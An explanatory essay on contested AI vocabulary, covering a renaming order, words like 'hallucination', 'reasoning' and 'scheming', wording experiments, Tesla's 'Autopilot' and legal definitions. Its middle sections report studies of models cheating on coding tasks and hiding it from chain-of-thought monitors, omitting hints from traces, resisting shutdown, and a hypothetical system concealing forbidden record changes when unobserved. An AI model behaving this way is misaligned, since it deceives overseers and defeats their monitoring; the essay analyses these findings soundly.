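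News organisations have mostly been free to ignore the order. In late November, Trump criticised a Fox News host for repeatedly saying "artificial intelligence" and claimed that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would make "super intelligence" mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026) explains that the commission oversees financial markets, so it has little authority over what broadcasters say.

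### Whether the name changes public fear

The order has changed official wording, but so far there are only predictions about its effect on public fear, and they conflict. The White House hopes the new name will make people think of the technology's promise. Lawler expects AI to seem just as frightening under any other name. Dubé thinks the new name could make people more afraid, because if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" sounds far more worrying.

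No published poll or experiment appears to have tested these predictions by comparing people's fear under the two names. In a YouGov poll from the week of the order, 53% of respondents chose "artificial intelligence" as the better term and 9% chose "super intelligence". This is good evidence that most Americans didn't want the change, but people can dislike a name without being frightened by it. Trump's vote on Truth Social is even less informative, since the participants were his own followers and the final choice did not include "artificial intelligence".

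*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. This may suggest that "super intelligence" is an unpromising name for a technology the government wants people to welcome. It doesn't show that the word frightened anyone, because voters who understood it in the older sense were objecting to a more powerful machine.

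Trump's ratings on AI don't show whether the rebrand changed opinion either. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported in early October, 25% of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58% were dissatisfied. In late November, Enten cited 30% approval of his handling of AI. The five-point difference can't be attributed to the rebrand, because satisfaction and approval are different questions and much else happened in between.

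Earlier experiments give some reason to expect the new name to have a small effect. Changing a name moved judgments by different amounts depending on the task, and "teammate" had opposing effects that largely cancelled out. "Super" could do the same by making the technology seem both more useful and more dangerous. But none of those experiments used a name so clearly associated with one politician. Republicans may like "Super Intelligence" and Democrats may dislike it because Trump chose it, regardless of what they think the words mean.

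A good experiment would separate the effect of the name "super intelligence" from the effect of Trump's preference for it. Researchers could give everyone the same description of a system, call it "artificial intelligence" for half of them and "super intelligence" for the rest, and tell half of each group that Trump prefers the second name. Detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between the names would again take about 390 people per group. Testing whether mentioning Trump changes that difference by 0.2 would take twice as many in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 people in all, which is a large but affordable survey.

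### The five questions applied to "Super Intelligence"

1. *Do the parties apply it to the same things?* They don't. In the technology industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical system, while the order covers software that has been in use for years. In writing, capitals and a space separate the two, but nobody can hear them. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, a briefing for privacy professionals, warns that organisations will have to work with both names, which may mean the same thing in one document and different things in another. If a federal form asked the bank whether it used Super Intelligence, an honest employee might well answer no.

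2. *Do the inferences it invites hold?* For most of the systems it covers, no. On 13 November, while a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the United States, a reporter asked the secretary of homeland security, Markwayne Mullin, about the possibility of an AI-related error. He replied that "we call it 'SI' around here" and that he couldn't rule anything out. Anyone who knew only the older sense could have concluded that a machine cleverer than any human might have stopped the country's air traffic. Trump himself remarked in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super".

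3. *Does it help anyone to predict or measure something?* The order's label can't, because its definition is identical to the one it replaces. The older concept does a little better. Good's argument predicts that a machine better than people at designing machines would speed up its own improvement, which researchers can look for. It is hard to measure, however, for most of the reasons that AGI is.

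4. *What turns on the borderline cases, and who gains?* Very little turns on them yet, since the order leaves the statutory boundary where it was. Much more would if Congress adopted a new definition. Wiley expects the draft to build on Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, in which he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. AI companies would benefit from a definition written in that spirit, so its exemptions deserve a close reading.

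5. *Can people still correct a mistake?* So far, yes. A later president could revoke the order in a day, and the exemption for existing documents means that most of the law still uses the old name. "Super Intelligence" is an imposed concept of the kind Shields describes, backed by formal authority and the threat of being called an enemy, but Newsom and the news media have simply declined to use it. Correction would be much harder if Congress wrote the name into statutes and agencies spent several years collecting data under it. Researchers who searched federal records for "superintelligence" would then find thousands of reports about ordinary software, and might miss the few about the machines that Good had in mind.

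## Mental words for what models do

"Super Intelligence" renames a whole technology, but many contested words describe what a single system does. Engineers say that a model "reasons", "hallucinates" or "schemes". Critics call the use of such *mental vocabulary* anthropomorphic because it applies words for human thought and motive to software.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott ridiculed colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" because they describe what a programmer hopes the code will do. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009) reports that McDermott admitted to making the mistakes he described.

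His remedy was to replace UNDERSTAND with a meaningless name like G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that the code understood something. *Truly Part of You*, on the Read the Sequences site, gives another of his examples. A program might represent the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking two items, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second item G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, and it no longer seems to know anything about happiness. A machine can still pass this test. A chatbot that correctly explains an unfamiliar contract would be just as impressive if its makers had named it G0034.

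Mitchell found the same problem in the names of tests. One set of language tasks was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When software beat human scores on tests like it, headlines said computers were becoming better readers than people, but some of that software had learned shortcuts that worked only on the test. Today's models read far better, but the test's name was not evidence that they would.

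Mental words may be hard to separate from AI research. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Phil Agre, who wrote in 1997 that the practical purpose of AI was to build systems whose operation people could narrate in words like "planning" and "learning". If he was right, an engineer who builds a "planner" chooses the mental word before writing any code.

### "Hallucination"

Suppose a bank's website chatbot tells a customer about a three-month payment holiday that the bank doesn't offer. Most engineers would call this a hallucination. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection that the word suggests a model perceives things and has experiences. Other words for the error suggest different causes, and therefore different ways to fix it.

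| Word | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model perceives something that isn't there | Improve its contact with reality, for example by connecting it to the bank's documents |
| Confabulation | The model fills a gap in its memory with something plausible, without noticing | Supply the missing information, or train the model to admit gaps |
| Bullshit | The model produces text without regard for whether it is true | Change what training rewards, and check its claims independently |
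| Error | None in particular | Find the cause first |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that shows no concern for the truth, whereas a liar pays attention to the truth to hide it. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that the term describes ChatGPT better than "hallucination" does. "Hallucination" suggests that a model misperceives the world while trying to report it, but they think ChatGPT is designed to produce plausible text, and it does this in the same way whether the text is true or false.

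Which word best fits the chatbot's error about the payment holiday depends on the cause. If the bank offered one in 2019 and the chatbot found the old web page, the fix is to delete the page, and none of the three mental words would lead an engineer to look there. If the documents don't mention payment holidays at all, "confabulation" is closer, and the fix is to give the chatbot the current policy or let it answer that it doesn't know.

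The cause may also lie in training. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes answers "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost half a point, the same guess would average 0.2 − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.2 points, and "I don't know" would score better. Researchers at OpenAI argued in 2025 that common tests of AI reward guessing in this way. "Bullshit" suggests this cause better than "hallucination" does, but the OpenAI researchers used "hallucinate" in their title, so the word evidently didn't keep them from finding the cause.

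"Bullshit" implies having no concern for the truth, which sounds like a defect of character, but developers can train a model to be more accurate. A reader who took the word to mean that a model's answers are worthless would also be wrong about current systems. "Error" is the safest choice when nobody knows the cause, but it is broad enough to include a slip in arithmetic.

Many engineers use "hallucination" to mean only false or unsupported output. The philosophers Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory and the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni call such words examples of *strategic polysemy* because they combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader everyday one. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces their abstract, which also lists "chain-of-thought", "alignment" and "agent". A company could use the everyday meaning in an advertisement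 and retreat to the technical one when a critic objects.

### "Reasoning"

Many models write a long passage before giving an answer. Developers call it a "reasoning trace" or "chain of thought". Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, prefer "intermediate tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). They accept that writing this text improves a model's answers, but deny that a user can read it to find out how the model reached its answer.

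Their best evidence comes from models trained on thousands of maze problems, each with its solution and a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to find it. The algorithm follows fixed rules, so software could check every step a model wrote. The validity of the steps was only loosely related to whether the model found the right path. The researchers then trained other models on records swapped between mazes, so that each maze came with the steps for a different one. These models solved mazes at least as well as the first group. Accuracy fell only when the training data mixed correct records with swapped ones.

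Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text works as an addition to the user's question. For a task T, there may be some extra text A that makes the model more likely to succeed:

P(correct answer | T and A) > P(correct answer | T)

This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a person. A model could therefore learn to write whatever text helps it most, and that text might resemble human reasoning only because the model learned from human writing.

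The maze models were small and specialised, so the result doesn't show that a leading chatbot's trace is equally meaningless. The same team found some further evidence in general models trained to answer questions, which gave better answers after training on incorrect steps paired with correct answers than after training on correct steps. Both experiments show that steps can help without being valid. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people can sometimes interpret a trace, but think this may be accidental and could disappear with further training.

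They also report a study in which people who couldn't check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the trace, or a summary of it, than if they saw the answer alone. That is a good reason for a bank not to show customers its chatbot's "thinking". But the study tested the effect of the displayed text, so it doesn't show that the word "reasoning" has the same effect.

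Safety researchers also read traces to catch misbehaviour. For this, a trace only has to help predict what the model does, even if it doesn't explain the answer. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that an automated monitor caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's trace than when it saw only the model's actions. When they trained a model not to write about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) accepts that traces improve performance but calls it unwise to rely on them for monitoring where safety is critical.

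A trace can be good evidence that a model misbehaved but poor evidence that it didn't. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but their traces mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. Suppose a model uses a hint half the time, mentions it in 25% of those cases, and never mentions it otherwise. A mention then proves that the model used the hint, but the lack of a mention lowers the probability that it did only from 50% to about 43%.

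A monitor that treats traces as clues can therefore be useful even if Kambhampati and colleagues are right. The word "reasoning" is misleading when it leads people to assume that a model's process had no problems because none appear in the trace. The term "intermediate tokens" avoids that implication, but it also doesn't suggest to an auditor that the text might be worth reading.

### "Scheming"

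"Scheming" suggests more than the other two words because it implies a motive. Summerfield and colleagues quote the usual definition, "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that people did not intend or want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had used the word more narrowly in 2023, for an AI that fakes good behaviour during training to gain power. An experiment can therefore find "scheming" in the first sense but provide little evidence of it in the second.

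A typical experiment gives a model a goal in a fictional setting and lets it discover that a forbidden step would help. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers reported remarkable conversations, and the press was enthusiastic. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded all the exchanges between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but did little more than ask repeatedly for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

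Summerfield and colleagues say much of the work on scheming has the same faults: it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions and doesn't specify what would count as scheming. They want better evidence because the danger, if real, would be serious. They don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

One of their proposals is to repeat an alarming experiment with a harmless story. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down may obey one instruction on some runs and the other on the rest. Researchers can describe this as resisting shutdown. But a model might waver just as often between an instruction to recommend one dessert and a statement that another dessert is better. If so, the first result would be evidence of confusion over conflicting instructions, and "scheming" would be the wrong word.

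Their criticism of the vocabulary is more philosophical. They counted 137 uses of "pretending" in a single paper on models that appear to fake good behaviour. A person who pretends keeps their own beliefs while acting out others, but a model can adopt so many characters that it is unclear which one would be pretending. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't shown any wish to hurt people. They similarly reserve "deception" for cases where the system gives false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth.

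Summerfield and colleagues also list the replies they expect from researchers who use the word "scheming." One is that models write about their plans to mislead people, so the scheming is visible in the text. Summerfield's team accepts this as suggestive, but for reasons like those Kambhampati's team gives, they don't treat a reasoning trace as a record of what the model thought.

Another reply is that scheming and obedience are compatible. A salesman who falsifies the accounts after being told to meet his target at any cost is both following an instruction and scheming. Summerfield and colleagues answer that behaviour which comes down to following instructions is less worrying and shouldn't be called scheming. Their second claim is weaker than their first, because the salesman's employer would want to know that he hides things when pressed, and people give AI systems ambitious targets too.

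Some researchers may also say that the ability to scheme is dangerous even if a model has no tendency to use it. Summerfield and colleagues agree that it creates a risk, but a smaller one, since people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This argument is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions is honest.

Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by measuring something narrower. In a 2025 study with OpenAI, Apollo Research measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule, as a proxy for scheming. Observers can agree that an action was covert without attributing a motive to the model. *Lessons from a Chimp* covers experiments up to mid-2025, so its objections may not apply to later ones with better controls.

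### The argument against mental words

The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mental words imply that a system has inner states, such as beliefs, intentions or experiences.
2. Readers draw that implication.
3. It distorts their judgments of how far to trust a system and how dangerous it is.
4. So people who write about AI should avoid mental words, unless they have separate evidence for the states.

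The first premise is true of only some words. People who buy a computer with more "memory" don't expect it to remember things as a person does. "Hallucination" may be losing its mental connotations among engineers, while "scheming" still strongly implies a motive. The third premise also assumes, though critics don't always say so, that the systems lack the inner states in question. If a model did have goals that it concealed, a reader who inferred this from "scheming" would be better informed.

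Critics have supported the other premises more with examples than with measurements. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive who said that the company's Watson system could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and suspects that such shorthand affects even experts' ideas about their own systems. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that policy documents can weaken accountability by presenting a system's output as its "judgement". That is plausible, since a bank could deflect blame by saying that its chatbot had made the decision. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* argues that anthropomorphising chatbots is especially dangerous for people prone to delusions. However, those people are usually talking to a chatbot that describes itself in human terms, which influences them much more than the verbs a journalist chooses.

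### In defence of mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to treat a system as having beliefs and desires whenever this predicts its behaviour well, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. A person playing a chess computer can't follow its millions of calculations, but can expect it to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett thought there was little more to having a belief than being reliably predictable in this way.

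Summerfield and colleagues also cite Dennett, but to warn that people adopt the intentional stance too easily when an animal or machine behaves a little like a person. This warning is consistent with using the stance to make predictions, because the predictions can turn out wrong. Someone who says that the bank's chatbot "wants to please" customers should expect it to agree with a customer who wrongly insists that payment holidays exist. If it corrects the customer instead, the description was a poor one.

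The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that people think of a chatbot as playing a role. We can say that Hamlet hesitates without meaning that the actor does, and we can likewise say that a chatbot's character is afraid or dishonest without attributing a mind to the software. Summerfield and colleagues use this idea to argue that a sinister performance reveals little about the model. Shanahan and his colleagues also pointed out that role play can have real consequences. If a chatbot playing a swindler persuades someone to send money to a real account, the victim loses that money even though the chatbot was only playing a role.

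The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that large language models literally have beliefs, knowledge and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and reason that answering a question requires knowledge, which in turn requires belief. They reject the common objection that a model is "just" predicting the next word, because a low-level description of a system doesn't settle what it can do at a higher level. A brain, for example, can be described as "just" a great many cells. A critic will probably object to the starting point instead and say that ChatGPT "answers" questions only in the sense that a calculator does. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right, a system could have beliefs without scheming, so each mental word would still need its own evidence.

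Avoiding mental words has a drawback too. Suppose the bank gives its AI system a rule never to alter old loan records, but it alters some and reports that it hasn't. An engineer could write that "output was inconsistent with instructions", which is true but sounds like a formatting fault. If further tests show that the system reports its changes accurately whenever an auditor is going to check the records, and falsely when nobody will, then "it conceals its changes" is a more useful description, because it gives the bank a reason to make its inspections unpredictable. An engineer who refused on principle to use the word "conceals" might never think of doing that.

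### Trust in products with human-like descriptions

Experiments can test whether mental words distort trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with eight pairs of invented products, including a legal adviser and an email assistant. Each of the 16 products had a human-like description and a plain one. The human-like versions presented a product as thinking, acting on its own, communicating, or having biological features such as "neural" networks. Each of 954 people saw every pair, with one product described in human-like terms and the other plainly, and chose the product they would trust more, the one that would give its users better output, or both.

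People chose the human-like description 51.0% of the time when they thought of themselves as the user (2,544 of 4,985 choices). If we treat each choice as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. An average effect of more than two or three points is therefore unlikely.

The average may hide effects in different directions. Human-like wording drew more trust for the pair of recommendation systems and the pair of personal assistants. Both pairs leaned that way in both studies, although the researchers changed the kind of human-like wording between studies. Plain wording drew more trust for a pair of drones in the first study but not in the second. With this many comparisons, a few should reach statistical significance by chance, so only the results that recurred deserve much weight.

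Some readers also misunderstood the plain descriptions. Inie and colleagues described the email assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of "powered by artificial intelligence", and one participant said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another preferred a legal program because they thought it didn't use neural networks, which the researchers had called "weighted networks". These two people trusted the products more because they did not realise what the products were, the opposite of what critics of mental vocabulary hope plain wording will achieve.

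Dorsch and Deroy (2025) tested a subtler contrast in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. People normally call a friend "trustworthy" but a car "reliable". The researchers gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them to judge three scenarios about AI in cars. Hou and colleagues cite this experiment and Inie's as finding no overall effect on judgments of AI products, but add that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the question asked.

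A system's design seems to matter more than the words other people use about it. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people use a financial adviser with various human-like features. People who found the adviser more human trusted it more, and through that trust saw less risk in following its advice. Seeming human lowered perceived risk among people who knew little about finance but tended to raise it among knowledgeable people. The researchers varied the design, but this analysis used each person's rating of how human the adviser seemed, so people who trusted it for other reasons may also have rated it as more human.

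### Eight pages with and without mental words

Hou and colleagues ran the fullest test of the critics' premises. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of three articles.

Four of the five packets explained a technology in a neutral tone, over seven or eight pages. The researchers prepared a human-like version and a plain one for each of two technologies, large language models and recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. They changed verbs that people associate with humans and who was acting, so that "AI is crafting content" would become "AI is being used to produce content". One human-like article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the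 mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet contained unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

The researchers measured 13 outcomes. Among other things, they asked who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, how well testing could make it safe, and whether its effect on society was good or bad.

They analysed the answers with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

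BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

If BF₀₁ is 4, the data are four times as likely if the wording has no effect as if it has one. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give "no effect" a probability of 80%. By convention, a BF₀₁ above 3 is at least moderate evidence of no effect, one below 1/3 is at least moderate evidence of an effect, and anything in between is inconclusive. BF₁₀ is the inverse, so a high value favours an effect. An ordinary significance test doesn't distinguish evidence of no effect from an inconclusive result.

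| Comparison | Outcomes favouring an effect | Outcomes favouring no effect | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like or plain wording, both technologies | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Human-like or plain wording, language models only | 1 (weakly) | 7 | 5 |
| Human-like or plain wording, recommendation systems only | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Before and after reading about dangers | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The wording made no apparent difference to 12 of the 13 outcomes when the researchers combined the results for the two technologies. The result for the other outcome, whether AI would equal human teachers, was inconclusive overall, with weak signs of an effect among people who read about language models. One such result among 13 could easily be chance.

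A Bayes factor also depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. If they expect a large one, a real but tiny effect can look like no effect. Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for each technology with expected effects half as large and one and a half times as large, and got similar results. By the power formula given earlier, an experiment with about 360 readers per wording could reliably detect effects down to about d = 0.2, so a smaller effect may exist.

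The packet about dangers was included to check that reading could change people's views in a single session. Its 97 readers became much more negative about AI's effect on society (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and less confident in safety testing (BF₁₀ = 36.87). This is strong evidence that content can change views even when wording doesn't. However, the questions about testing were different before and after reading, so that difference may explain some of the drop in confidence. The results for loss of human control were inconclusive even after three articles on catastrophe, so the check doesn't show that the experiment could have detected a change in every outcome.

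Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot in their own words, before and after reading. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more human-like language after the texts about danger, but their Bayes factor of 2.671 is below the conventional threshold of 3. The comparison between human-like and plain wording was inconclusive by the same standard (BF₀₁ = 2.893).

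These results count most against the critics' third premise. Readers may still infer that a system has a mind, as students did when they saw more agency and conscious experience in an AI "teammate" than in a "tool". Hou and colleagues didn't ask their readers whether a language model has beliefs or feelings, so they can't tell whether the readers failed to infer a mind or inferred one without changing their risk judgments. Most of their questions were also about AI in general. A word could affect how much someone relies on a particular chatbot without changing their opinion of AI as a whole. Similarly, vivid accounts of an autonomous assistant changed people's view of that assistant far more than their fear of AI.

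A single session also can't undo what people have already read. About 89% of the participants had used a chatbot, and most had probably seen years of headlines about machines that think. Those who read the plain packet avoided that language for less than an hour, so the two groups differed only slightly in their total exposure to it. If mental words influence people gradually, they may have already affected both groups before the experiment. A shift too small to detect among 815 people could still matter across a whole electorate if it lasted, but nobody questioned the participants again weeks later.

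The experiment also cannot show how mental words affect specialists, because Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI. McDermott thought that a wishful name most misleads the programmer who chose it. Testing the effect on specialists would mean giving two groups of AI researchers the same records of a model's behaviour, with words like "pretends" in one group's notes and plain descriptions in the other's, and asking each group what experiment they would run next.

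## Product names and legal definitions

Most experiments on wording record what people think. The names of driver-assistance systems are a good place to look for effects on behaviour as well, because a driver who expects too much of a car may stop watching the road. Legal definitions matter because they can decide whether a company has any duties at all.

### What drivers expect of "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. It is a "Level 2" system on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, which means the driver has to supervise it the whole time.

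In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, telephoned 2,005 US drivers to ask about five Level 2 systems. These were Autopilot, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, and Traffic Jam Assist, a name that both Audi and Acura used. Interviewers gave drivers each system's name but did not name its maker or describe the system. Eric Teoh published the results in *What's in a Name?* (2020), which is unrelated to the study of AI "teammates" with the same title.

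Drivers in the survey were most likely to consider each behaviour safe when the system was called Autopilot. With that name, 48% thought it was safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name (about d = 0.35). Napping seemed safe to 6%, compared with 3% for the other systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* concludes that the name "Autopilot" signals to drivers that they can stop paying attention. That goes a little further than the survey, which measured what drivers considered safe rather than what they did.

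Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving, which it allowed on mapped highways while a camera checked that the driver was looking ahead. Yet fewer people thought it safe to let go of the wheel with Super Cruise than with Autopilot, so they can't have been relying on accurate knowledge of the systems. But Autopilot was also by far the best known, and some respondents had probably seen videos of Teslas driving themselves, so the survey can't separate the effect of the name from that of the product's reputation. Few respondents had a Level 2 system of their own, and experience with one might have corrected their beliefs.

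A later experiment randomly assigned drivers to different descriptions of the same car. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation summary, some participants received training that stressed the system's abilities and how it would reduce their workload, while others learned more about its limitations and their own responsibility. Both groups answered questions, then drove the car on a Maryland highway. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) concludes that subtle differences in such information strongly influence what people expect and understand. The researchers also invented two names for the system, "AutonoDrive" in the optimistic training and "DriveAssist" in the cautious one. Because the name and the content changed together, this was emphasis framing, and the name alone may have had very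 little effect.

### From belief to crashes

Someone who thinks it is safe to nap in a Tesla may never own one. To link a product name to road deaths, researchers would need to show that the name changes what people believe, that owners still hold the belief after driving the car, that they drive differently because of it, and that they crash more often as a result.

A 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. People who knew only the names, however, had thought Super Cruise was less capable than Autopilot. Being able to let go of the wheel probably influenced Super Cruise users more than the name did, although people who buy different cars may also differ in how much risk they accept.

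The evidence on crashes comes mostly from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. In an investigation it closed in April 2024, the agency examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot was or may have been in use. In at least 13 fatal crashes, foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. The agency criticised the name because it thought it could lead drivers to trust the system too much. It also found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged, while letting them do a great deal. Because the same cars had both the misleading name and the weak safeguards, the crash reports can't show how many deaths, if any, a different name would have prevented.

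A direct test would need the same system on sale under two names, and a very large number of cars. Suppose one name raised fatal crashes by a fifth. If chance makes crash counts vary in the usual way, researchers who wanted 80% power would need m fatal crashes under the better name, where

0.2m = 2.8 × √(2.2m).

The left side is the number of extra crashes under the worse name, and √(2.2m) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two counts. Solving for m gives about 430, more than thirty times the 13 that the regulator identified. Studies of where drivers look and keep their hands are more practical, because those behaviours occur on every trip.

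### California's case against Tesla

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading advertising over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", the name of a more expensive system that also required supervision. Under state law, the department didn't need to prove that either name had caused a crash. An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in 2025 and agreed with the department. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

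Tesla's name "Autopilot" is defensible in its technical sense, because an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot who watches it. But in everyday speech, someone "on autopilot" isn't paying attention. The name is therefore another case of strategic polysemy, since the company can use the broad meaning in advertisements and the narrow one in court.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the department adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence. On 17 February 2026 the department announced that neither suspension would go ahead. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action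 to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) explains that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and had earlier changed "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that the driver must supervise.

This remedy changed advertisements. An earlier recall, in December 2023, went further by requiring Tesla to update the software in about two million cars to give drivers stronger warnings. A new name may help future buyers, but it can't do much for someone who bought the car in 2021 and still believes what the old name suggested.

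### What a legal definition covers

A legal definition imposes no duties unless another provision attaches them to it. Congress wrote the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) for a national research programme, and the Super Intelligence order later borrowed it. The definition covers the bank's loan program but doesn't by itself require the bank to do anything.

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to several labels. It defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Software that only carries out rules written by people falls outside the Act because it does not infer. An AI system's objectives can be explicit or implicit under the Act, while the American definition mentions only objectives that humans define.

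That boundary matters to the bank because the Act lists assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. That listing brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, but only if the software is an AI system. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission placed some uses of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for scoring loans, outside the definition. A bank therefore has a reason to tell a European regulator that its program is a simple statistical model, though that label would not help an applicant whom the program wrongly refused.

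The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. Its provider must document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, such as testing for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

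California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one trained on a broad data set with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The most demanding duties fall on "large frontier developers", which according to the National Law Review are those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must still publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

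New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same labels. Lawmakers originally paired the 10²⁶ threshold with a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that revenue now distinguishes large developers from others, instead of compute. Governor Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws still differ in places, such as the deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California.

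| Legal label | The bank's loan program | A chatbot whose model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" (US federal law) | Covered | Covered |
| "AI system" (EU) | Probably covered, unless it is a simple enough statistical model | Covered |
| "General-purpose AI model" (EU) | Not covered | Model covered, and presumed to carry systemic risk |
| "Frontier model" (California and New York) | Not covered | Not covered |

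### Counting operations

Legislators chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. A count of operations also leaves less to argue about than a word such as "capable", as do the dates that replaced "AGI" in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

For a typical language model, the number of operations in the main training run is roughly

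C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each token requires about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. It is therefore above the European line and below the American ones.

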